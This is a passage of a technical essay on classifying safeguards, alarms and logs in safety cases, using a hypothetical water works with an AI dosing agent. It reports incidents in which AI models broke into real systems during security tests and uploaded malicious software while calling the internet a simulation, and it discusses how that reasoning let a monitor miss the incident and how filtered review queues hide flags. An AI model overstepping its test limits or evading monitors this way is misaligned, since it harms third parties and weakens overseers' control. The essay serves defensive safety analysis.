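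Event trees handle timing badly. Each branch is either yes or no, but an alert that arrives after 30 minutes doesn't clearly fit either. If the operator needs 15 minutes to close the valve, that alert is a failure, and the analyst has to know this before drawing the branch. The method also needs a definite starting event, such as a time-stamped overdose command. The drift has no obvious first moment, and it is in the table only because someone had already identified it.

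### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram puts a single event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards on the left make the event less likely, and those on the right limit its consequences. Touzet and colleagues describe the bow-tie as a fault tree and an event tree joined at the centre.

The bow-tie diagram is easy to explain to people who have never done a hazard analysis. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risks in AI agents, interviewers asked each participant to put a risk they had tried to reduce at the centre of the diagram. The participants then added causes, consequences and the controls they had used, technical or not.

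A monitor's position depends on the event at the centre of the diagram. If that event is "badly dosed water enters the pipe", the filter and the limiter are on the left and the monitor is on the right. If it is "badly dosed water reaches a customer", all three are on the left, and a reader might conclude that the monitor prevents the hazard, even though the monitor itself is the same. Two teams that disagree about whether the monitor is preventive may have chosen different central events, so it helps to agree on the event first.

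Any safeguard on the right must also be able to work after the event. In an AI example from Touzet and colleagues, the central event is a human losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. They list human-in-the-loop oversight among the safeguards on the right, but it is unclear how much of that oversight would remain after control is lost.

The main weakness of a bow-tie diagram for classification is that it shows each safeguard as a separate barrier across a line. The log isn't a barrier, so it usually doesn't appear. If the works later added a second monitor that read the same log, the diagram would show two barriers but not the log they share.

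### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of failure. The analyst draws the system as a set of loops, in each of which a controller, either a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a process model, which is its current estimate of the state of the process. At the works, the operator's process model might be that the chlorine is normal, and the operator will leave the valve open until that model changes.

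Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control loops, identifies the control actions that could be unsafe, and then looks for scenarios that would explain them. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller doesn't take it when it is needed.
- The controller takes it when it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
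- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Much the same questions work for a component that only supplies information. Here they are for the four protective components at the works:

| Component | Absent | Wrong | Late | Triggered needlessly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose filter | Overdose commands go on to the limiter | It misreads the unit and passes an overdose | The pump acts before the check ends | It refuses a normal command, and the pump keeps its previous dose |
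| Pump limiter | Commands that the filter missed take full effect | Its cap is too high | Some overdosed water gets past | It holds the dose too low |
| Monitor | The operator hears nothing | It reports a normal level during an overdose | Too little of the 40 minutes remains | The operator shuts off good water and may trust the next alert less |
| Log | The monitor has nothing to read | The monitor works from false readings | The monitor works from old readings | Surplus entries fill the storage and crowd out new readings |

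People most often skip the last column, because a safeguard that acts too readily seems to err on the safe side. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft had a safeguard that blocked them until switches registered weight on the wheels. After an unusually soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate and the reversers stayed blocked. The pilots, who expected the reversers to deploy as usual, applied high engine power to stop faster. This accelerated the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

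The dose filter is a similar kind of protection. At the works, a needless refusal does little harm because the pump keeps its previous dose. If the pump instead stopped after every refusal, a run of needless refusals would leave the water without chlorine, and the filter would be a source of the underdosing hazard.

As far as anyone could tell, every part of the Tupolev's protection worked as its designers had specified. A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, separates such cases from ordinary breakdowns. It assigns fault trees to scenarios that are both unreliable and unsafe, and STPA to both those and scenarios that are reliable but unsafe. Chain B is reliable but unsafe. The filter and the limiter work correctly throughout, and the agent may be working as intended too, since its supplier sells it as a way to spend less on chlorine. *STAMP/STPA Informed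 Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) makes the general point that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

An analyst using STPA also reaches the log, but by a different path from the fault tree. The analyst starts from a controller's responsibility, works out what information the controller needs to carry it out, and traces where that information comes from. The operator must close the valve when the dose is wrong, and so must know the chlorine level. The operator gets the level from the monitor, which gets it from the log.

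Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, and at lower cost. They developed or teach the method, and the handbook deliberately leaves out most references, so a reader can't easily check their claim. STPA would have found both chains at the works, but because it gives no probabilities, it could not have shown that the drift accounts for nearly all of the harm.

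### An STPA study of loss of control

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) applies STPA to monitoring at AI companies. It considers a generic developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The study defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. In its control structure, the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent are the controllers, and the company's code is the controlled process.

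One of their eight hazards is that critical monitoring data is "filtered solely by automated components before reaching a human controller". This hazard fits the monitoring arrangement they reconstruct from public documents. An AI model reads the agent's sessions and flags suspicious ones, and a second automated stage discards most of the flags and summarises the rest. A small team then reviews tens of cases a week.

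This arrangement is reasonable because nobody could read all the sessions, but the reviewers can't tell from the summaries what the earlier stages threw away. Carlucci and colleagues therefore require that people also have access to data that has not been filtered or interpreted exclusively by automated components. If people lack that access, the system must detect this and provide the source data. If losses have already occurred, the company must review the decisions people made from the filtered data.

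The stage that discards flags belongs in the hazard chain wherever the safety case relies on the reviewers. If it discards the one flag that mattered, the result is the same as if the monitor had never raised it. The stage would be easy to misclassify because it never blocks the agent's actions, and an inventory might list it as a tool for saving reviewers' time.

The works has the same problem on a small scale, because the operator sees only data that has passed through the log and the monitor. The constraint as written requires only that the data be available, so a control-room dial wired directly to the sensor would meet it, but the dial would help only if the operator looked at it.

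By the handbook's rules, automated filtering of monitoring data is arguably a cause of a hazard rather than a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give an unannounced brake failure as an example of a cause mistaken for a hazard. The distinction matters little for classification, since the filtering stage has a role either way, but it matters more for completeness, because an analyst who lists causes as hazards may think they have identified more hazards than they have.

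Carlucci and colleagues also trace how a command to shut down the agent could come too late. In one scenario, the safety team makes the right decision, but the approval procedure takes too long. In another, the warning exists but waits in a queue. Neither case requires a component to break. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios and grouped them into 35 types. Several of these types would make good test cases for a monitor, which may measure the wrong property, show an old state, or bury the real signal in routine data.

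They considered fault trees, event trees and bow-ties but rejected them, arguing that these methods trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also rejected numerical estimates for this risk because there is no agreed way to divide it into steps and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate. Touzet and colleagues favour at least some quantification because numbers make scenarios easier to compare and to correct as evidence arrives, but they too warn against trusting figures just because they look precise.

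The water works can use both control loops to look for hazard chains and trees to quantify them. Someone writing a safety case about a new kind of AI hazard may have only the control loops. The study is also better suited to suggesting what to check than to supporting claims about real companies. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, expect that other analysts would draw the structure differently, and have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice.

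### The roles a component can have

Once the author has asked the four questions of a component in each chain, its role is usually clear. Seven roles cover the components at the works:

| Role | What the component does | Example at the works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the hazard | Its behaviour can start a chain | The dosing agent |
| Prevention | Stops the hazard from arising | The dose filter and the pump limiter |
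| Detection with automatic response | Senses the hazard and acts on it without a person | None yet; a program that stopped the pump at a high reading would qualify |
| Detection that needs a human | Senses the hazard and tells someone who can act | The monitor |
| Supervision of another safeguard | Checks that a safeguard is working | The program that checks every minute whether the dose filter is running |
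| Record used later | Helps people investigate or correct the system afterwards | The log, when engineers study a past overdose |
| No role | Its failure changes nothing in any chain | The program that prints invoices |

Detection that needs a human response is only part of a safeguard, because the human must also have a way to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring, which carries information to the overseer, from intervention, which carries the overseer's decision back to the system. If the operator can see an overdose but has no valve to close, the monitor has no protective effect in that chain. The framework also allows further layers of oversight above the first, and components that supervise another safeguard belong in those layers.

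One component can have several roles. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The guardrail can pass the action, block it or send back a correction. If the agent keeps failing the check, the guardrail blocks the action permanently, alerts a person and forwards the full interaction history. The block is prevention, the alert is detection that needs a human, and the history may serve as a record afterwards. A developer who tested only the blocking would not know whether the alert reaches anyone.

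The log at the works also has two roles. Listing it in an inventory only as a record would leave out the role that matters in Chains A and B.

A component's role can also depend on when it acts. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring their internal agents after a session ends. The monitor's risk score may therefore arrive when the agent's code is already part of the company's systems. The score is only a record if the code does its damage at once, but it is a warning that someone can still act on if the damage takes a week.

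A component's role therefore depends on the hazard chain, and an author should record its role for each chain. The dose filter is prevention in Chain A but has no role in Chain B. If the safety case lists it only as "prevention", a reviewer checking for protection against underdosing could wrongly count it as a safeguard.

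## Alarms that only inform and logs that only record

The monitor and the log at the water works do not control the chlorine. Chemical and oil companies have relied for decades on alarms that only inform an operator, and their engineers have rules for how much protection they may claim from such an alarm in a safety case.

### The credit for an alarm

Process engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply that rate by each independent safeguard's probability of failure on demand. A safeguard's credit is the reduction in risk that they may claim for it. If a safeguard fails on one demand in ten, its credit is a factor of ten.

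Engineers can usually claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk for an alarm and its operator. The 2003 guidance to IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, allows a plant to claim up to this much without building the alarm to the standard. To claim more, engineers must design the whole chain to the standard, including the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment that the operator uses to end the hazard. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduced this guidance as *Functional safety* (2008), and the International Electrotechnical Commission has since published a newer edition of the series (IEC, 2016). *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives similar figures. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred at best.

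Even the factor of ten has conditions:

- Someone has documented what the operator must do when the alarm sounds.
- The operator has enough time to do it.
- The operator has had training in doing it.
- The alarm has its own sensor, separate from the control system whose failure it should catch and from any automatic shutdown system behind it.

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013) adds that a valid layer must be auditable. The works would therefore need records of how the monitor and the operator performed in tests.

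The time condition is easy to misjudge. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* (2010) includes the operator's decision as well as the corrective action in the response time. At the works, the performance standards allow 2 minutes for the alert and 15 for the operator to close the valve, 17 minutes in total. Water takes 40 minutes to reach the first customer, but if the valve is 10 minutes upstream of that customer, badly dosed water passes the valve after 30. That leaves the operator a margin of 13 minutes, and a works with its valve nearer the dosing point might have none.

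The works stays within the usual limit. Without detection, wrong doses would reach customers 0.105 times a year, or about once in ten years. With detection, they would do so about once in 80 years, so the credit for detection is a factor of 8.5. The monitor and operator alone would justify a full factor of ten, but they depend on a log that is unavailable 2% of the time. Because of that 2%, even a perfect monitor and a perfect operator could not justify a claim above a factor of 50 while the readings come through this log.

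A second alarm would add limited protection because the same operator responds to both. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of wrong doses and the operator fails to act on 5% of alerts. A second, independent and equally reliable monitor would cut the share of wrong doses without an alert to 0.25%, but the operator would still fail to act on 5% of alerts. The combined failure rate would fall from about 10% to about 5%, whereas multiplying two credits of ten gives 1%. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a practitioner's guide from The Petro Solutions, accordingly advises crediting only one alarm per event in most cases.

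HSE states that alarm systems are "not normally safety related" unless the plant's operator claims that they fail less than once in ten demands. HSE uses this threshold to decide which alarms need a formal integrity level, and it expects the others to be well designed too. The monitor at the works can therefore have safety status without a formal integrity level. Losing it would make harm more than eight times as frequent, so it passes the failure-consequence test.

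An advantage of relying on a person is that they can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, as the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) points out. At the works, an operator who saw a reading jump from 1 to 9 milligrams per litre while the pump was off would suspect the sensor.

### An AI monitor with a review queue

Many AI monitors send their alerts to a queue instead of a control room. Suppose the works adds a language model that reads the dosing agent's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious, and an engineer reads the flags at 9 a.m. each weekday. A flag raised at 10 a.m. on Monday waits 23 hours, and one raised at 10 a.m. on Friday waits 71. This monitor gets no credit against a sudden overdose, however accurate it is, because customers will have drunk the water before anyone reads the flag.

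It might earn credit against the slow drift in Chain B. If the agent's reasoning starts to favour smaller doses three weeks before the chlorine falls too low, a delay of a day or even a weekend does little harm. But the delay depends on the length of the queue. If the monitor raises 30 flags a day and the engineer reads 20, the backlog grows by ten every working day. After 30 working days there are 300 unread flags, and a new one waits 15 working days, which is three weeks. The protection has disappeared even though the monitor and the engineer are working as before. If the engineer instead reads a random 20 each day and discards the rest, a third of the flags get no review and the credit can't exceed a factor of three.

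The queue also needs a defined action, such as "switch the works to a fixed dose and call the duty operator", which a person can practise and a reviewer can check. "Investigate" is too vague, since two engineers could investigate the same flag and do different things. For alarms with a higher claim, HSE reports industry guidance that the alarm should stay in view while it is active, but in most queues each new flag pushes older ones down the list.

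Reviewers can mistake true alarms for false ones and dismiss them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which the company trains its models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A plant that claims credit for its alarm queue should measure how often the engineer dismisses a correct flag, perhaps by adding a few known cases to the queue.

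The condition about separate sensors is harder to meet when the monitor reads the agent's reasoning. In one 2026 incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public website while repeatedly describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later ran a new monitor over the record and found that it would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor was much like an alarm that shares a sensor with the controller, since the false account that accompanied the harmful actions also hid them. At the works, a monitor that compares the agent's reasoning with a separate chlorine reading would come closer to meeting the condition.

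### The August 2003 blackout

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in northern Ohio, lost its control-room alarms on 14 August 2003, less than two hours before power failures began to cascade across parts of the United States and Canada. The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), established this sequence:

| Time | Event | What the control room knew |
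| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives; the alarm and logging software then stalls | Apparently nothing |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line trips and reconnects | A neighbouring company calls at 14:32, but FirstEnergy has no alarm or log entry and its operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and the stalled program moves to the backup | Nothing; an automatic page goes to computer staff |
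| 14:54 | The backup server fails too | Nothing; computer staff receive another page but don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines hits a tree and trips | Nothing |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it | Nothing; the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The second and third lines trip | Callers report problems that the operators' own screens don't seem to confirm |
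| 15:42 | An operator tells computer staff about the alarm problem | The alarms are not working |
| About 16:06 | The cascade begins | |

(One operator's handwritten or typed log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell when the operator made it.)

FirstEnergy's control system kept collecting mostly valid readings throughout. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the screens by hand, although this would have been slow and difficult. They didn't search because they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was normal. For the same reason, they discounted accurate reports from neighbouring companies, a nuclear plant and their own field staff. A failed alarm that people still trust can therefore be worse than no alarm, since operators without one would know to check the readings themselves.

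FirstEnergy could have configured the system to warn operators when the alarm function failed, but had not. By the time the operators and computer staff discussed a full restart, conditions on the grid were precarious. They decided against it because they would have had even less information during the restart.

The Task Force sorts the causes into four groups. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council didn't understand the weaknesses of the local grid, FirstEnergy didn't recognise that its system was deteriorating, it let trees grow too close to its lines, and the organisations overseeing the wider grid gave poor real-time support. The alarm failure belongs to the second group. Even in that group, the Task Force mostly lists missing procedures for telling operators whether their tools were working, testing the tools after repairs, and communicating between computer staff and operators.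 FirstEnergy also had no backup tool for seeing the state of its grid.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the electricity industry's reliability body, NERC, goes further. It rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but a hazard analysis also has to trace how the alarm's failure affected what the operators did next. After such an analysis, the alarms would be hard to call inessential, even though they resemble the grid warning that the European Commission's draft guidelines would exclude.

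The works has a similar gap. Its checking program watches the dose filter, but nothing watches the monitor. If the monitor stopped, the operator's screen would show no alerts, just as on a normal day. Showing the time of the latest reading on that screen and sending a test alert after every restart would help.

### Three Mile Island and Regulatory Guide 1.97

Operators can also have too many alarms. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and its core partly melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The plant's designers had recognised this danger but never resolved it. The printer that listed the alarms fell hours behind events, then jammed and lost information.

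An alarm list that arrives hours late is nearly useless to an operator trying to control a reactor, but an investigator can still use it. If the printer jams and loses entries, those entries are unavailable to both.

Several instruments also went off the top or bottom of their scales. A chlorine sensor that reads no higher than 5 milligrams per litre would have the same weakness. It could trigger an alert above 3, but the operator could not tell a dose of 5 from one of 10, or judge how much water to flush away.

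In December 1980 the American nuclear regulator issued new guidance on instruments for use during accidents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Instrumentation for Light-Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants to Assess Plant and Environs Conditions* (1980), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.97, Revision 2. It sorts the quantities that a plant measures into five types, according to the decisions and actions that depend on them. The right-hand column carries the idea over to the works:

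| Type | What the operators learn | Rough equivalent at the works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | When to take a planned manual action that no automatic system takes | Chlorine just after the dosing point |
| B | Whether the plant is achieving a safety function, such as cooling the core | Chlorine just before the first customer |
| C | Whether a barrier to the release of radioactive material has failed or might fail | Flow past the closed valve |
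| D | Whether an individual safety system is operating | Status of the dose filter |
| E | How much radioactive material is escaping | Chlorine at customers' taps |

The regulator lists specific quantities for Types B to E but leaves each plant to identify its own Type A quantities, because these depend on which actions the designer assigns to people. The chlorine reading is Type A because only the operator can close the valve. If the works installed a program that closed the valve automatically, the same reading might no longer be Type A.

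A second scale sets how good the instrument must be. Category 1, the strictest, requires that operators still get the information they need after any single failure in the instruments or their power supply, on top of the failures in the accident itself. Category 3 requires only good commercial equipment. Type A quantities and the most direct indicators in Types B and C are in Category 1, so an instrument can face the strictest requirements even if it only informs operators. Backup readings are generally in Category 3. An instrument that serves several types must meet the strictest requirements among them.

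The guide treats recordings the same way. If operators need to see a trend immediately, a dedicated recorder must keep it continuously available. Otherwise, a computer may store the data and display them on request.

Later versions keep the classification by use. In Revision 4, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced the prescribed list of quantities with criteria for selecting them. Revision 5, the commission's *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), endorses, with some exceptions, a standard that has a sixth type, F. That standard is also published as IEC's *Criteria for accident monitoring instrumentation for nuclear power generating stations* (2017).

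### Three roles of a log

A log can be a live input to a monitor, the basis for a later response, or evidence for the safety case. The log at the works has all three roles, and each requires different qualities.

A log that serves as a live input to a monitor has to deliver each reading promptly and in the right order. It fails in this role if its records arrive an hour late, even if they are complete. Gaps in last month's entries don't affect this role.

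Staff can use the log in a later response to limit harm that has already begun. Suppose an overdose enters the water from 02:10 to 02:35 and nobody stops it. It reaches the first customer at 02:50, and staff at the works need to know which streets to warn. With an accurate log, they could work that out within minutes. If the log's clock is an hour fast, they may warn the wrong households. The log helps only if someone opens it, so the safety case should name that person and what would prompt them to look.

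The log provides evidence for figures such as the filter's 5% miss rate. In four years the agent sends about 40 overdose commands, and the filter misses two. But suppose the filter writes this part of the log and records only the commands it recognises as doses. The two it missed were in an unexpected unit, so it neither refused nor logged them. The log shows 38 overdose commands and 38 refusals, and the author concludes that the filter misses none. If the pump recorded what it received, the author could compare the two records.

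HSE recommends logging some engineering faults instead of raising a standing alarm, so that operators don't face alarms that need no action from them. It adds that the plant may need a system for assessing the logged events in time for maintenance staff to act. Someone has to check the log to find these events, because they no longer appear on the alarm screen.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs

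On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude's task in the tests was to find a hidden piece of information by attacking a fictional company. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner had left internet access open.

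The logs existed from the start, but they led to no response for months. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves.

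The logs supported a quick response once somebody read them, but they did nothing to limit the harm before then. For example, Claude's malicious software package had been publicly available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Before the incidents, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on samples of evaluation transcripts after the tests. Sampling can measure a common fault well but is a poor way to catch a rare one, because a random 5% sample has a 5% chance of including any particular run. Anthropic has since added a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so it has a preventive role that the stored transcripts did not.

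The review also produced evidence that a developer might use in a safety case. Anthropic reported three incidents, spread over six runs, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. A developer might cite such a result to argue that these events are rare and that it has found them all. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, questioned the second claim in a letter on 2 September (Casar, 2026). He complained that Anthropic had not fully answered what period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

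Anthropic later reported that its first search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The evidence was in the log, but the search had not covered it, so the figure of 141,006 was a better measure of how much had been searched than of how large the problem was.

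Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first review, but finding four known cases is a weak test of how many incidents a search misses. A search that misses one serious incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

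The transcripts were also limited as evidence of what caused the incidents. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had written that it believed the environment was a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation as too strong, because it examined the models more closely and found biased reasoning and recklessness. As part of that work, it restarted a model from points in the recorded transcripts and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's actions until that evidence was unambiguous. A log detailed enough for such experiments is more useful to an investigator than one that stores only the model's final actions.

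### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers.

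These duties depend on the system's legal category, so they don't show what a particular log does in a hazard chain. If a works stored the agent's logs for six months and nobody read them, they would have no effect on the water. The dose filter probably isn't an AI system, so the Act may not require a log of its refusals, even though the filter's miss rate in the safety case comes from that log.

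Keeping logs for only six months may also leave too little evidence. The agent sends about five overdose commands in that time. A filter that misses 5% of such commands has a 77% chance of stopping all five, so a six-month log would usually make it look perfect. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and was discovered in August or later. A company that deleted such transcripts after six months could not have found it.

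Aviation regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, which store flight data and cockpit sound and are designed to survive a crash. Nobody on board uses a recorder's data to fly the aircraft, so it can't protect the flight it records, but it protects later flights if investigators use it to find a fault and somebody corrects that fault.

The log at the works helps protect the water because the monitor reads each entry while the water it describes is still in the pipe. If engineers connected the monitor directly to the sensor, the log would become much more like a flight recorder. Detection would no longer be affected by the 2% of the time when the log is unavailable, and the expected rate of harm would fall from once in about 80 years to once in about 95. Any duty under the AI Act to keep the log would stay the same.

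## Grading a component once its role is known

The team at the water works still has to divide its 300 testing hours among the components with safety status. Several industries have schemes that set a level of rigour based on a component's role. The schemes measure different things, so a log can get a high grade under one and no grade under another.

### Control and severity in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense grades software by how much control it has over a hazard and how severe the resulting accident could be. The method is part of *MIL-STD-882E*, the 2012 standard for military equipment whose severity thresholds also define "safety-critical". Engineers who follow it don't estimate how often software fails. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, quotes the reason: reliability figures for software "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Engineers instead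 assign the software to one of five control categories:

- **Autonomous:** the software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can intervene in time.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls the equipment but independent safeguards have time to intervene, or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately.
- **Redundant fault-tolerant:** the software issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, and several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition.
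- **Influential:** the software gives operators safety information, but they don't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies or carries safety information.

The category and the severity together give a criticality index, from 1 (the most work) to 5 (none):

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
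| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. They may leave out the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. The standard only outlines these tasks. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a separate guide from the American armed services' software safety authorities (JS-SSA), covers them. A team that leaves the work unfinished has to record the software as a risk, which ranges from "high" at index 1 to "low" at index 4.

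An overdose at the works could put several customers in hospital, so its severity is "critical". The monitor is semi-autonomous because the operator must act on its alert at once, so it gets index 2 even though it controls nothing. The filter could get index 2 or 3, depending on whether a reviewer accepts the limiter and the monitor as redundant safeguards behind it. The log carries the readings the monitor depends on, so it can't be in the lowest category and should have the same index as the monitor. If engineers wired the monitor directly to the sensor, the log would probably drop to index 4, since staff would still use it to decide which streets to warn.

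The scheme gives proper weight to components that only inform people. But it does not account for how often a safeguard faces a demand, and the filter faces about a hundred times as many demands as the monitor.

### Failure probability in IEC 61508

Process engineers more often grade protection by how rarely it must fail. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, from which the process-industry standard IEC 61511 derives. Its 2010 edition has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of failure probabilities. The middle column applies to protection that faces at most one demand a year, and the right-hand column to protection that faces more:

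| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers find the level by working backwards from the risk they will tolerate. Suppose the works accepts one harmful event in 1,000 years. With 0.105 wrong doses a year, detection may fail on at most 0.001 / 0.105 = 0.0095 of them, which is in the SIL 2 band.

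Detection currently fails on 11.8% of demands, which is too often even for SIL 1. The works would need a program that closes the valve automatically, because a better monitor would still depend on an operator, and even HSE's best figure for an operator, one failure in a hundred, exceeds 0.0095.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, not to the monitor or the log alone. The function's permitted probability of failure covers the monitor, log, sensor, operator and valve together, and the log's 2% unavailability is already about twice that limit. An engineer would have to make the log much more reliable or stop routing the readings through it. If nobody used the log until after an incident, it would be outside the function and the standard would not assign it a SIL.

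The filter shows why the choice of column matters. It misses 5% of overdose commands, which looks like SIL 1. But it faces ten such commands a year, so the right-hand column applies. The filter misses half a command a year, or roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, and SIL 1 allows at most 10⁻⁵, which is about one failure in 11 years. (For software, engineers mostly support a SIL with evidence of how they developed the program, since they can seldom measure failure rates this low.)

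### Usage levels for AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Neither scheme was designed for machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, grades an AI component by its relationship to a safety function:

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example at the works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | In the safety function, and able to make its decisions automatically | A language model that closes the valve |
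| A2 | In the safety function, but unable to make its decisions automatically | A language model that warns the operator |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety function, which can (B1) or can't (B2) decide automatically | A coding assistant that helped write the filter |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The dosing agent |
| D | Outside it, and unable to affect it because engineers have separated the two | A forecast of electricity bills on another computer |

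The report combines the usage level with a judgement about whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to the technology, need additional methods, or have no adequate methods yet. It only gives guidance. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is designed to follow it with requirements, so an author who cites a usage level should name the document and edition.

The dose filter and the log at the works contain no AI, so they have no usage level and ordinary safety standards apply to them. A monitor that compares a reading with fixed limits also has no usage level. The language model that reads the agent's reasoning would be at A2 if the safety case relied on its flags. A second model that discards most of those flags before anyone sees them is harder to grade, because it determines what the operator finds out without making any decision about the valve.

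The dosing agent gets only level C even though it can start both hazard chains. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that designers should aim for this kind of arrangement. Its example is a car that uses AI for adaptive cruise control. The AI needs little safety evidence if a separate collision-avoidance function, built from radar and simple rules, stops the car from hitting anything. The safety case then needs evidence about that function and its independence from the AI.

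The same reasoning can change a monitor's grade even when its code is identical. Winther and Fredriksen describe a monitor that returns control from an AI to older control software when the process starts to go wrong. In a plant with a separate safety system, this monitor mainly prevents needless shutdowns, and the safety case author has to show only that neither the monitor nor the AI can interfere with the safety system. In a plant without one, the author has to show that the monitor acts before the process becomes unsafe, that the older software can then keep it safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older software fail.

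Winther and Fredriksen treat an AI that often triggers the safety system as more of a reliability problem than a safety problem. That is right only if the safety system almost never fails, because each activation is also a demand that it could fail to meet. If the dosing agent sent 100 gross overdose commands a year instead of ten, with the same safeguards, the expected rate of harm would rise by 43%. Level C is also hard to justify for the slow drift, because the only protection is a monitor and an operator who together miss one case in ten.

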